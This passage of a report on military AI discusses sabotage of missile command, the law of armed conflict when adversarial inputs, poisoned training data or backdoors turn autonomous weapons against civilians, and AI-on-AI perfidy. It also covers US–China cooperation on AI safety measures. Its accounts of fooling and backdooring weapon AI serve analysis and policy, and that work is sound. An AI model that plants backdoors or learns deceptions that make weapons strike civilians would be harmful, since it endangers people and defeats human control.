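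Gartzke and Lindsay discussed the report in *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch* (Good Authority, 2017). They saw some logic in using sabotage to slow North Korea's testing. They worried more about attacks designed to stop a real launch, because American leaders might take more risks if they believed they could block North Korea's missiles, while North Korea might wrongly believe its missiles would make the Americans back down. They thought this danger was greatest between a country with strong cyber forces and a much weaker nuclear state.

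Several North Korean tests failed, but CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* found no concrete evidence that American cyberattacks caused the failures. New missiles often fail without sabotage. The public record therefore doesn't establish whether the sabotage worked or how often the United States tried it.

Suspicion of sabotage could change North Korea's behaviour even if the sabotage had never disabled a missile. The Diplomat's *US Left-of-Launch Cyber Efforts Might Increase Korean Peninsula Nuclear Dangers* (2018) argues that Kim Jong-un could not know whether the United States had tampered with the missiles or their parts, and would try harder to make sure that they could be used. One likely response was to loosen control over the weapons, which would increase the risk of accidental or unauthorised use, the danger that the United States most wants to avoid in peacetime.

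Wargames provide some evidence of such responses. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a 2023 study, players' overconfidence in their cyberattacks encouraged more aggressive strikes on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerability to cyberattacks encouraged players to delegate or automate launch authority. Both responses resemble the effects strategists feared from attacks on Soviet command, though players in a game do not bear the consequences of a mistake.

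The same argument is much weaker for an ordinary drone than for AI that warns of a nuclear attack or finds an enemy's missile submarines. Armies routinely hide what their conventional weapons can do, and a government is unlikely to risk national destruction because it trusts its drones' software.

### Promising not to interfere

Rivals could agree on restraint more easily if each could check the other's conduct. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a backdoor that works as intended looks like ordinary software until its trigger appears. Gartzke and Lindsay saw the same obstacle to a ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command, because such attacks depend on deception. Spying and preparing sabotage also involve many of the same methods, so a government that finds an intruder in its network may not be able to tell which promise, if any, its rival has broken.

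The essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests confidence-building measures for military AI, modelled on Cold War arrangements between rivals. These might include advance notice of exercises or a hotline for reporting malfunctions. A hotline would let the border drone's owner explain that an attack on a tractor was an error. But if the neighbour had planted a backdoor in the drone, the neighbour would have to decide whether to admit that the backdoor might have caused the error.

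## Who is responsible when a deceived weapon hits civilians

If an army tricks an enemy weapon and the weapon kills villagers, the weapon's owner can blame the trick, and the army behind the trick can answer that it did not fire the weapon. The law of armed conflict puts its strictest duties on whoever carries out an "attack", so responsibility depends largely on which side's actions count as the attack.

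### What the law asks of each side

Most of the relevant rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it. The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", in defence as well as in offence, and four of its rules matter here:

- *Distinction*: a force may direct attacks only at military targets, never at civilians.
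- *Proportionality*: an attacker must hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- *Precautions in attack*: an attacker must check the target and do what is feasible to keep civilian harm low.
- *Precautions against the effects of attack*: each side must do what it can to protect civilians under its own control from the dangers of the fighting.

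Militaries must also take "constant care" to spare civilians in every operation, even one that is not an attack. This duty is much vaguer than the rules for attackers, and it does not require anyone to weigh civilian deaths against military gain.

Deceiving the enemy is lawful in itself. Camouflage, plywood tanks and false radio signals are all lawful "ruses". The treaty prohibits "perfidy", which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by making them believe that the law protects you, for instance by pretending to surrender.

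### The turtles at the market

*Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), an Articles of War post by the legal researcher Jonathan Kwik, opens with a hypothetical massacre. An army called Alpha occupies a small town and guards it with AI-controlled sentry guns, which have never mistaken a villager for a soldier. Alpha's enemy, Beta, makes toy turtles with a pattern on their shells that the guns' software classifies as a rifle, and a vendor gives the toys away. The guns shoot dozens of people carrying them home from the market, and Alpha then withdraws every gun.

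In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90 percent confidence, even when they turned it around.

Beta would clearly have been the attacker if it had hacked the guns and aimed them at the villagers, but it only handed out toy turtles, which is not a violent act. Alpha's guns shot the villagers, but nobody in Alpha's army wanted that or could have seen anything wrong with the turtles. Kwik worries that both sides could plausibly deny having had enough control to take precautions, so neither would take any.

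*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) covers two kinds of trick that work only on AI. Adversarial inputs, such as the turtle, require no access to the weapon. The other kind is poisoned training data, which may plant a backdoor.

### A test of foreseeable harm

Lawyers had already met a similar problem with cyberattacks, since computer code is no more violent than a toy. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by a group of legal experts, counts a cyber operation as an attack if someone could reasonably expect it to injure people or damage objects. Kwik applied the same idea to AI and sorted the tricks by what the deceiver wants from them:

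| What the deceiver wants (Kwik's term) | Example | Is the trick an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon fires at its owner's forces (military false positive) | Alpha's guns take Alpha's tanks for Beta's | Yes |
| The weapon fires at civilians (civilian false positive) | The turtles | Yes |
| The weapon wastes its shots, no matter on what (agnostic false positive) | Banners on buildings draw the guns' fire | If the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |
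| The weapon overlooks the deceiver's forces (false negative) | A pattern on uniforms hides Beta's soldiers | Normally not |
| The weapon makes more errors of any kind (random drop) | Smoke, or training data with random faults | If the deceiver could reasonably foresee the harm |

The toy turtles are therefore an easy case. Beta wanted the guns to kill villagers, so handing out the turtles was an attack on civilians and perhaps a war crime.

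The deceiver's responsibility is less clear when it does not care where the shots go. The *Oslo Manual* of 2020, another non-binding expert study, holds an interfering party responsible as an attacker if it chooses the targets or intends the weapon to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the party merely foresees indiscriminate strikes, the manual suggests only that it may have breached the duty of constant care and the duty to protect civilians under its control. Kwik would treat it as the attacker in this case too. The owner often cannot detect the trick before the weapon fires, so the deceiver may be the only one able to consider the risk to civilians in time.

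Foreseeability depends heavily on timing. In one of Kwik's examples, an army poisons a system so that it opens fire more readily, but the owner will not use the system until next month and will choose where and how to use it. Kwik considers the harm too remote for the poisoning to count as an attack, though it may still breach the duty of constant care. A backdoor is the most likely of these tricks to count as an attack, because the deceiver decides when to trigger it.

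One awkward result is that a state that carelessly corrupts a rival's data, without knowing what the weapon will do, may have lighter duties than one that plans the failure in detail. Conti's proposal to limit triggers to defined military scenarios would reduce the danger to civilians, but under Kwik's test it would also make the United States more clearly the attacker when a trigger worked.

### Three changes to the story

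Suppose Beta leaves the villagers alone and sews a pattern on its soldiers' uniforms that keeps the guns from targeting them. Nobody gets hurt, so this is ordinary camouflage. Some lawyers would still call it an attack if it did enough damage to Alpha's military capacity, but Kwik notes that this label would make little difference, since an attacker whose trick endangers no civilians can easily meet its duties. The case changes if the camouflage makes a weapon miss instead of preventing it from firing. Smoke that blinds a guided bomb may send it into a field or a crowded street, and Beta has little influence over where it lands. Beta can foresee the harm much better if it puts up the smoke beside a full market than in open country.

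Suppose Alpha launches a drone at a Beta supply truck, and Beta sends it elsewhere with a false signal. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, has called this kind of deflection a "parry". In Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), he suggested that the violence is still Alpha's if Beta does not direct the drone at another target. Under Kwik's test, Beta would be the attacker if it could reasonably foresee that the drone would hurt someone.

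An invented example shows why it matters whether the signal is an attack or a parry. The truck is empty, and Beta can save it only by sending the drone towards a town, where it has a one-in-four chance of killing 20 people. Five expected deaths are plainly excessive for an empty truck, so the law forbids the signal if it is an attack. If it is a parry, Beta does not have to weigh the truck against the townspeople. Beta still owes constant care, which in Kwik's view rules out a trick that will obviously send a weapon on a rampage through a crowded street. It is much less clear whether that duty rules out a one-in-four chance of killing 20 people.

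Kwik's argument fits the turtle example better than it fits satellite spoofing. It relies on the weapon's owner being unable to notice the trick, but every army that flies drones knows about spoofing and can plan for it. The argument also seems hard to reconcile with the treaty's definition of an attack as "violence against the adversary". During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik presumes that the purpose was to protect military targets. If British officials could foresee where the bombs would fall, the test seems to make Britain an attacker of its own towns.

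In the last variation, Beta takes over the drone's controls. The *Oslo Manual* holds whoever "wrests control" of a weapon responsible for its use, depending on how much control they have and for how long. Boothby likewise saw a strong argument that Beta becomes the attacker if it then uses the drone to cause death or damage on Alpha's side. But control may be incomplete. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a practice case from NATO's cyber defence centre, the attacker redirects one of four missiles, the defenders hack and redirect two, and the two states struggle for control of the fourth. If a weapon crashes into civilians during such a struggle, the *Oslo Manual* accepts that it may be impossible to hold either side responsible.

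Criminal law adds the problem of finding a person to prosecute. Boothby imagined a weapon whose AI chose its target and a defensive system whose AI then diverted the weapon into civilians. No human on either side chose that outcome, and a court might not be able to deal sensibly with such a case even if it had the evidence.

### What the deceived side still owes

Gary Corn, formerly the chief lawyer of US Cyber Command, worried about the opposite danger. If corrupting an enemy's decisions counts as controlling its weapon, the enemy might claim that it no longer had to take precautions. Corn (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, compared machine deception with the dummy parachutists that the Allies dropped on several inhabited parts of Normandy on D-Day to draw German troops away from the beaches. German soldiers hunting for the dummies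 still had to avoid shooting villagers.

Kwik argues that the owner's duties continue even when the deceiver is the attacker. One side's violation does not release the other from its obligations, just as an army facing human shields must still consider their lives even though the enemy put them there. The owner has to keep monitoring its weapons and step in if they start to endanger civilians. Kwik limits these duties to tricks the owner could foresee and identify. Alpha could hardly have predicted the first toy turtles, but it would have no such excuse if it put the same guns back without fixing them and the toys reappeared.

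This largely answers Corn's objection, but it also means that Kwik's test gives the deceiver a share of the responsibility rather than transferring all of it. Villagers may be better protected when both sides have duties, provided that neither relies on the other to take care.

In Boothby's view, owners must do everything feasible to protect a weapon from known kinds of interference that would make it indiscriminate. For the border drone, that could mean adding a camera to check its satellite position or training it on pictures of decoys. Both would also make the drone harder to defeat. A government that presses its neighbour to obey the law of war may therefore be asking for a drone that its own spoofers and decoys cannot fool.

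### Pretending to be protected

If the uniform pattern makes the guns classify Beta's soldiers as Red Cross staff, it also raises the question of perfidy. Kwik argued in 2024 that this was probably not perfidy, because the treaty's definition requires the enemy to "believe" something and a machine only runs its program. The argument for perfidy would be stronger if a human operator saw the false label and called off a strike because of it.

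Two years later, Kwik took a broader view with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026). They describe a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits the identification codes of a medical convoy. The enemy's surveillance software recommends holding fire, so its weapons don't fire. The convoy then releases armed drones that kill the defenders. They think this is perfidy even though no human was deceived. Their test is whether the false signal caused the system to hold its fire.

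They argue that the more reliably an army's software spares ambulances, the more easily an enemy can exploit it by posing as one. If the law allowed this deception, armies would have reason to make their software ignore the signals that identify ambulances, and real ambulances would lose their protection. A rival wants software that spares ambulances in both peace and war, and the ban on perfidy makes this safety feature less risky for the owner to keep.

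The argument works best for signals that everyone recognises. Beta's engineers might find by trial and error that certain sunglasses make the guns ignore their wearers, without learning whether the software classifies the wearers as medics or as bushes. It would be hard to show that Beta meant to abuse the Red Cross's protection. A state might also say that its software had discovered the deception by itself. Velenczei warned at an April 2026 workshop, described in NUS CIL's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), that systems that learn by experiment could discover such deceptions on their own. Velenczei proposed testing weapons for this behaviour before use and requiring human oversight whenever they deal with protected signals.

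Beta could also make Alpha's software detect dozens of civilians who aren't there on the roof of an arms depot, so that Alpha cancels a strike as disproportionate. Kwik was inclined not to call this human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger, but thought lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

### When the weapon lands outside the war

Kwik's framework covers two parties, the weapon's owner and its deceiver. The strike on the Latvian fuel depot also involved a third party, Latvia. A state's duty to protect civilians under its own control does not extend to people across a border. The old Hague rules on mines and torpedoes gave neutral ships some protection from stray weapons, but Additional Protocol I has no equivalent for a drone that an enemy has sent off course.

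A country outside the war can also appeal to Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which forbids states from using force against each other. Boothby considered a case in which State A deflects State B's missile into neighbouring State C. Defensive measures that harm no third country do not in themselves amount to a use of force, but Boothby left open whether A, B or both would breach the Charter if the missile killed people in C. The answer may depend on whether either state knew in advance where the missile would go.

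Intent is central to the dispute. In *Ukrainian drone incursions into Baltic states, Russian electronic warfare countermeasures*, on the website Just Security, Schmitt and Klonowska (2026) distinguish between Russia diverting the Ukrainian drones on purpose and sending them into NATO airspace as an unintended effect of defending itself. Van Benthem and Schmitt (2026), in *Drones over Europe*, discuss more generally whether unintended harm can breach the ban on force. A post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog treats intent as irrelevant and calls the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 a clear violation of the ban. But those were Russia's own drones, and applying the same view to a state that knocks somebody else's drone off course is a further step.

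Even if Russia had used force against Latvia, Latvia could not automatically strike back at the transmitter. A state may use force in self-defence only after an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force qualify, as EPC's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* explains. One damaged depot with empty tanks would probably not qualify.

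An attacker has to allow for what the enemy can be expected to do. The first drones to stray in March may have surprised Ukraine, but by November it knew that attacks on the Gulf of Finland ports regularly sent some of its drones into neighbouring countries. It therefore had more reason to change the drones' routes or improve their navigation, whatever Russia's own responsibility.

### Rules still being written

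The law clearly permits a state to make an enemy's weapon fail, but there is dispute over how far it regulates where the weapon then comes down. Governments have done little to settle this. Ukraine apologised for some of the stray drones, but an apology is not an admission of legal responsibility.

International talks have focused on the weapons' owners. A review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, where governments had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), much of the debate is about meaningful human control, which would be required of the side that launches a weapon.

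The law on tampering before a war is even less clear, because most of the law of armed conflict does not yet apply. White told the April workshop that the rules on sovereignty, intervention and the use of force give only partial guidance on poisoning a rival's data in peacetime.

The fullest attempt at an answer may come from the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which experts began drafting in January 2025. The Lieber Institute lists workshops on state responsibility and on military operations that are not attacks, the two subjects on which a deceiver's duties most depend. Kwik is helping to draft the manual, and Schmitt is one of the project's leaders. The institute expects work to continue into 2027, and NUS CIL gives 2028 as the publication date. The manual will interpret existing law without creating any, and its leaders want it to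 reflect a range of reasonable opinions, so it may record the disagreement over deflected weapons without resolving it.

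## What happened when states considered making rivals' weapons safer

At least four times, the United States has considered helping a rival, or a country that might become one, keep its nuclear weapons safe. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared these decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using government records and interviews. The decisions concerned coded locks, such as permissive action links (PALs), and other devices that prevent accidents or unauthorized use.

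| Country and period | What the United States did | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Shared the basic design of its locks | The Soviet Union might put secure weapons on full alert more readily |
| China, 1990–1999 | Withheld its locks | China might learn to pick American locks |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Withheld its locks but gave other security help | Pakistan might keep its weapons assembled |
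| Russia, 1994–2007 | Shared warhead safety technology | Thieves might get hold of a weapon |

In the Soviet case, the fear about effectiveness was mainly about how Soviet leaders would behave. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful or accurate, but leaders who no longer worried about a rogue officer might keep more missiles ready to fire, which is the posture effect that strategic models describe. The Kennedy administration shared the basic design anyway. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites Ding for two reasons why sharing was possible: both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

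It is hard to tell whether the fear came true. Soviet missiles were much readier to fire in the 1970s than in 1962, but fuels that crews could leave in the rocket would explain the change even if locks played no part.

The United States feared that China could learn to open American locks by studying them. China would have needed an American weapon to use that knowledge, so the danger was fairly remote. David Sanger and William Broad of the New York Times reported in 2007 that experts in the Clinton administration also thought the technology would improve Chinese warheads. Of the four cases, this comes closest to a state refusing safety help because it would make a rival's weapons better.

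China had been willing to learn in less sensitive fields. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, describes it in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) as an eager latecomer to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. Contacts between U.S. and Chinese weapons laboratories ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs.

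According to Sanger and Broad, Washington debated sharing weapon locks with Pakistan after its nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Weapons scientists tended to favour sharing, while State Department officials thought it would break American law and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty forbids helping any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers to make nuclear weapons. In 1998 the Clinton administration still hoped that Pakistan would give up its weapons. The Bush administration later spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters and night-vision goggles.

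Peter Feaver, whose models with Niou concerned new nuclear states, remarked that disassembled weapons may be preferable to locked ones. Neither a thief nor a frightened officer can set off a weapon with only half of it. A good lock removes one of the reasons for keeping the halves apart, so American help with locks might have replaced a strong safeguard with a weaker one and left Pakistan able to fire sooner. India had the most to lose from that and had no part in the American decision.

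Sanger and Broad also reported suspicion in Pakistan that American equipment might contain a secret "kill switch" for turning the weapons off. Frketic and colleagues had predicted a similar suspicion.

By 1994, American officials worried less about Russian warheads working in a war than about someone stealing one. The United States and Russia declassified some information about warheads so that their engineers could discuss safety and security, and the exchanges continued for years.

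### Trust between engineers

Ding attributes the pattern more to the technology than to fear. A simple lock is mostly an idea that one government can explain to another in a conversation. A complex lock has to fit a particular warhead, and much of its builders' knowledge is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing the work and cannot easily write it down. Engineers from both countries have to talk in detail over a long time to pass that knowledge on. The two sides will do this only if they trust each other, because the side receiving help may have to describe its own warheads and the side giving it may reveal how its own locks fail.

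This fits the cases reasonably well. The first American locks needed little explanation, so the United States could share them with the Soviet Union even during the Berlin and Cuban crises. Thirty years later, American locks were far more complicated. The United States shared safety technology with Russia, where laboratories had built working relationships, but not with China or Pakistan.

Other explanations also fit these decisions. War with Russia seemed unlikely in the mid-1990s, so even a repair that improved Russian weapons would have passed the reversal condition. The law made it harder to help Pakistan, but not China or Russia. We cannot separate these explanations using only four decisions by one government. The Soviet case is the most informative because the United States shared the lock even though the chance of war was high. That makes sense if officials thought the lock added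 little or nothing to Soviet fighting power.

Some methods fall between trust and refusal. In the 1970s the United States helped France, an ally, through "negative guidance", which participants also called "20 questions". French scientists described their plans, and American scientists told them whether they were on the right track. This can reveal a lot, since twenty yes-or-no answers are in principle enough to pick one design out of about a million.

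NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear security, says that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement between the United States and China in this field, ten years after the two countries opened a joint training centre outside Beijing. Experts still met there in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue. If Ding is right, help with anything complicated would have to start with rebuilding these relationships.

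### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, who founded Georgetown's CSET and later headed RAND, has called for a permissive action link for AI. The appeal is that the United States would develop a device that stops AI weapons from doing what nobody ordered, and would then want its rivals to have it.

An arming code for a drone would be about as easy to share as the original PAL, since both are separate from the parts that make the weapon effective. Better target recognition is harder to share because a rival would need suitable training pictures and probably advice on its own network. In that respect, it looks more like the complicated devices that Ding says require trust.

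It would also raise the trade-off that Imbrie and Kania described in 2019, between preventing accidents and speeding up a competitor's military AI. They favoured measures to correct misperceptions, make policies more transparent and guard against inadvertent escalation. Their example was Poseidon, a self-steering Russian underwater drone that would carry a nuclear warhead and that Russia reportedly planned to deploy by 2027. The United States would want Poseidon to navigate very well in peacetime, when a wrong turn could put a nuclear weapon in a harbour, but badly in a war.

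Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise on the technology. Its final report, published in 2021, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from China and Russia. The commission also called for talks with both countries about how AI could affect a crisis, and for international standards for developing, testing and using autonomous weapons. It opposed a ban on such weapons, partly because nobody could check whether rivals were complying.

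The commission was asking for promises, conversations and shared standards, none of which would put American software into a Chinese weapon. These measures are less likely than technical help to improve a rival's drones, but they also do less to stop those drones from malfunctioning.

### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the agreements of autumn 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments. The Geneva talks did not continue under the next American administration.

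Talks resumed under President Donald Trump. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first one took place in September, as part of the countries' trade consultations. The setting matters because trade officials lack expertise in how a border drone selects targets.

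The main American proposal was a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a step toward transparency between the two leading AI powers. Meanwhile, Trump was resisting calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up. Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought the two countries could cooperate on crisis management and shared cybersecurity weaknesses, but saw mistrust as an obstacle.

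Later that week Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the agreement for the Chinese side and said the dialogue would continue in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed that their armed forces would sign a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, but the Chinese statement gave few details. By November the plans for the dialogue included sharing methods of testing AI models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

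The announcement closest to weapons came after the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. AsiaOne reported these remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

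Much depends on what counts as "major". A drone firing at one truck near a disputed border would hardly count, but it could start a major military action. "Involved" is also vague, since humans were involved in both Patriot shootings of 2003 and did not prevent them.

If both armies kept the promise strictly, each would benefit from the other's compliance in peace and also in war, because waiting for human approval usually slows an attack. That delay also gives each army a reason to cheat, and an outside observer can't tell an approved strike from an automatic one.

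### Four risks of cooperating on AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers from universities and institutes including Oxford, RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, tried to work out which kinds of AI safety research rivals could share. They were answering critics who see any cooperation on AI as a threat to national security. They asked whether joint work in each area could:

- advance the most capable AI systems in the world generally;
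- help a rival catch up with, or get further ahead of, the country it is working with;
- expose sensitive information, for example about weapons or power grids;
- give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor.

They treated the first two risks separately because a country might accept progress that everyone shares but refuse to help a rival close a gap. The table combines them to save space.

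| Area | Effect on capabilities | Information at risk | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: ways to check claims about an AI system or its computers | Usually little, though some checks could reveal properties that the developers had not known about | Hardware designs and data-centre security | A hidden flaw could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and definitions | Minimal if they write down what everyone already knows | Little if they avoid military detail | No direct access to AI systems, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
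| Infrastructure: shared computers and research software | Other projects could reuse it, though rivals could watch each other's progress on it | Details of national systems it builds on | Misuse of the computers, or backdoors |
| Evaluations: tests of ability and safety | Little direct effect, but ways of getting the best out of a model could help a rival | Sensitive for subjects such as cyberattack | Joint tests may give outsiders access to models |

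They judged cooperation to be easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but did not rule out the last two. Differences within an area can be larger than those between areas. For example, a joint test for biased answers reveals very little, while a joint test of whether a model can attack a power grid might require someone to describe the grid.

Bucknall and colleagues used the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent. It let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to photograph it. The cameras had to be of a certified type and resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the other would see. AI verification could likewise confirm a particular claim, such as how much computing power a company had used, without revealing anything else. To guard against hidden flaws in the verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggested developing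 them in public and paying people who find bugs.

For weapons, their criteria must also include whether cooperation would make the weapon harder to defeat in a war. The benchmark comparisons suggested that this is separate from whether the weapon's AI becomes more capable in general.

This changes some of the judgements. Bucknall and colleagues thought that joint work on testing the software that supervises AI systems, including its resistance to cyberattacks and intentional subversion, avoided the risks of testing the models themselves. But on the border drone, software that is good at detecting subversion would also detect the neighbour's false commands. Formal verification, which aims to prove that a system meets a specification, might also uncover a flaw that the neighbour hoped to exploit.

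They also left the size of the benefits to later research. A government that used only their criteria would prefer harmless cooperation, even if it prevented no accidents.

### What each measure would give the rival

Bucknall and colleagues did not consider weapons one by one, but their questions, together with the added one about war, can be used to roughly rank the kinds of help that the border drone's neighbour could offer.

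*Incident notification* is the safest option. A hotline doesn't change the drone, so it adds nothing to the drone's fighting power. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a good precedent. They promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Each also promised to improve its own safeguards, but neither had to show the other how.

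The value of a notification depends on how often governments tell the truth. Suppose that of every 100 drones that cross the border, 95 cross by accident and five are attacking. Suppose also that the owner reports 90 percent of the accidents and falsely reports half of the attacks as accidents.

| | Accidents | Attacks | Chance that the drone is attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner reports an accident | 85.5 | 2.5 | 2.8% |
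| Owner stays silent | 9.5 | 2.5 | 20.8% |

Without a hotline, the neighbour would put the chance of an attack at 5 percent every time. With one, a report is reassuring even though the owner sometimes lies. But silence becomes alarming, so an accident that the owner fails to notice, or is too embarrassed to report, is more dangerous than it would be without a hotline. A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

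A notification reveals that a weapon failed and, if it is detailed, how. If the drone's owner explains that sunlight on a wet roof confused the software, the neighbour learns a way to confuse it deliberately. The report can leave out the cause, because the neighbour only needs to know where the drone is, whether it is armed and whether anyone meant to send it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals first agree on what counts as an AI incident, then on who reports what to whom.

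*Abort and authentication protocols* carry somewhat more risk. In a typical design, the operator's equipment digitally signs the abort command with a secret key, and the drone aborts only if the signature is valid. Each command also includes a new number, so an enemy cannot reuse a recorded abort command. These checks prevent outsiders from stopping or redirecting the drone in peace or war. They don't protect against jamming, which keeps the command from reaching the drone.

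The neighbour therefore loses only its chance of forging a command, and how much it loses depends on how good that chance was. Suppose a secure protocol cuts the risk of an accident by one percentage point, and the neighbour had a 10 percent chance of breaking the old protocol in a war. Breaking it would have cut the drones' effectiveness from 60 to 30 percent, so the new protocol adds an average of three percentage points to their effectiveness. With the earlier figures of 100 units for an accident and 500 for fully effective drones, the neighbour benefits from the protocol only if the chance of war is below 6 percent. If it had only a 1 percent chance of breaking the old protocol, that threshold rises to 40 percent.

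The old fear about sharing the locks with China applies less here. Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about them except the key, so a government can share such a design and still trust its own weapons. It should not share its own equipment or software, which may contain mistakes that are not in the design.

The hardest thing to agree on is what the drone should do when it loses contact. The neighbour would like it to return home, because the neighbour could then defeat it by jamming, while the owner would prefer it to continue its mission.

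Test methods vary a great deal. From any test, the owner learns which faults to repair, and engineers get a score to improve. A drone tested on tractors and trucks in fog will probably get better at recognising vehicles generally. If the test includes decoys and false signals, the owner can use it to train the drone for the war.

Small tests are safer to share, but they provide little evidence about rare accidents. If a drone makes no mistakes on 1,000 pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (a standard rule for 95 percent confidence is to divide three by the number of trials). At that rate, a hundred drones that each examine 1,000 vehicles a day would make about 300 mistakes daily. To be equally confident of no more than one mistake in a million, the owner would need three million pictures without a mistake. The easiest source would be recordings of real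 patrols, which would reveal what the neighbour's cameras can see and where they have been pointed.

The choice of tests is revealing too. An army that worries a lot about snow glare has probably had trouble with it.

*Robustness training* gives the rival the most, because it changes the network that finds targets. In the earlier example, fog training alone was worth offering unless war was quite likely, but adding decoy detection made the offer a bad one at almost any chance of war. To train the drone against decoys, the neighbour would also have to show the drone's owner its own decoys or similar ones.

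| Measure | What the rival gains in war | What the giver reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Almost nothing | That its own weapon failed, and perhaps why |
| Abort and authentication protocols | Protection from false commands, but not from jamming | Little, if the design does not depend on secrecy |
| Tests in ordinary conditions | Some help in finding faults | What its forces worry about, and perhaps what its cameras see |
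| Training for ordinary conditions | Better recognition of real targets | Pictures from its cameras |
| Tests with decoys and false signals | A list of weaknesses to repair | Its methods of deception |
| Training against decoys and false signals | Weapons that are much harder to fool | What its decoys look like |

The order can vary. A neighbour whose war plan depended on forging abort commands would rank the secure protocol near the bottom. A measure near the top may also do little good. Notification cannot stop a drone from firing at a tractor, though it may keep the two governments from going to war over it.

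So far the American and Chinese governments have agreed on the first item and discussed the third. But their talks concern AI in general, and a channel for alerts about commercial models may never carry a message about a weapon.

### What published research already gives away

A sceptic might say that the ranking doesn't matter, because rivals can read published research. Adversarial training, robustness scoreboards and much of the defensive software are public. Researchers in the United States and China also write more papers together than researchers in any other two countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety. Some of the most useful ideas came from China. A team at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory introduced deep residual networks in 2015, and many of the image classifiers that researchers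 have since tried to make robust are based on that design.

The objection is right that a government protects nothing by refusing to mention methods such as adversarial training to a rival. But if the rival already has everything it needs, official help will not prevent any accidents either. Suppose the drone's owner would work out a repair on its own in three years. A neighbour that shares the repair now gets three years of fewer accidents, and the help makes it face better drones only if war comes within those three years. Compared with a case where the owner would never find the repair, the benefit and the risk are both smaller by roughly the same proportion, so the decision matters less but usually comes out the same way.

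Published papers also rarely contain pictures from military cameras, the error rate at which an army grounds its drones, or the small adjustments that make a method work on a particular machine. This information is the AI equivalent of the tacit knowledge in Ding's cases. A rival would gain it by working with American engineers rather than just reading their papers, and it would help the rival fight as well as avoid accidents.

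Incident notification is different because a state can't get it from published research. A state can have every published robustness method and still have no way to tell its neighbour, at any hour, that a drone has crossed the border by accident.
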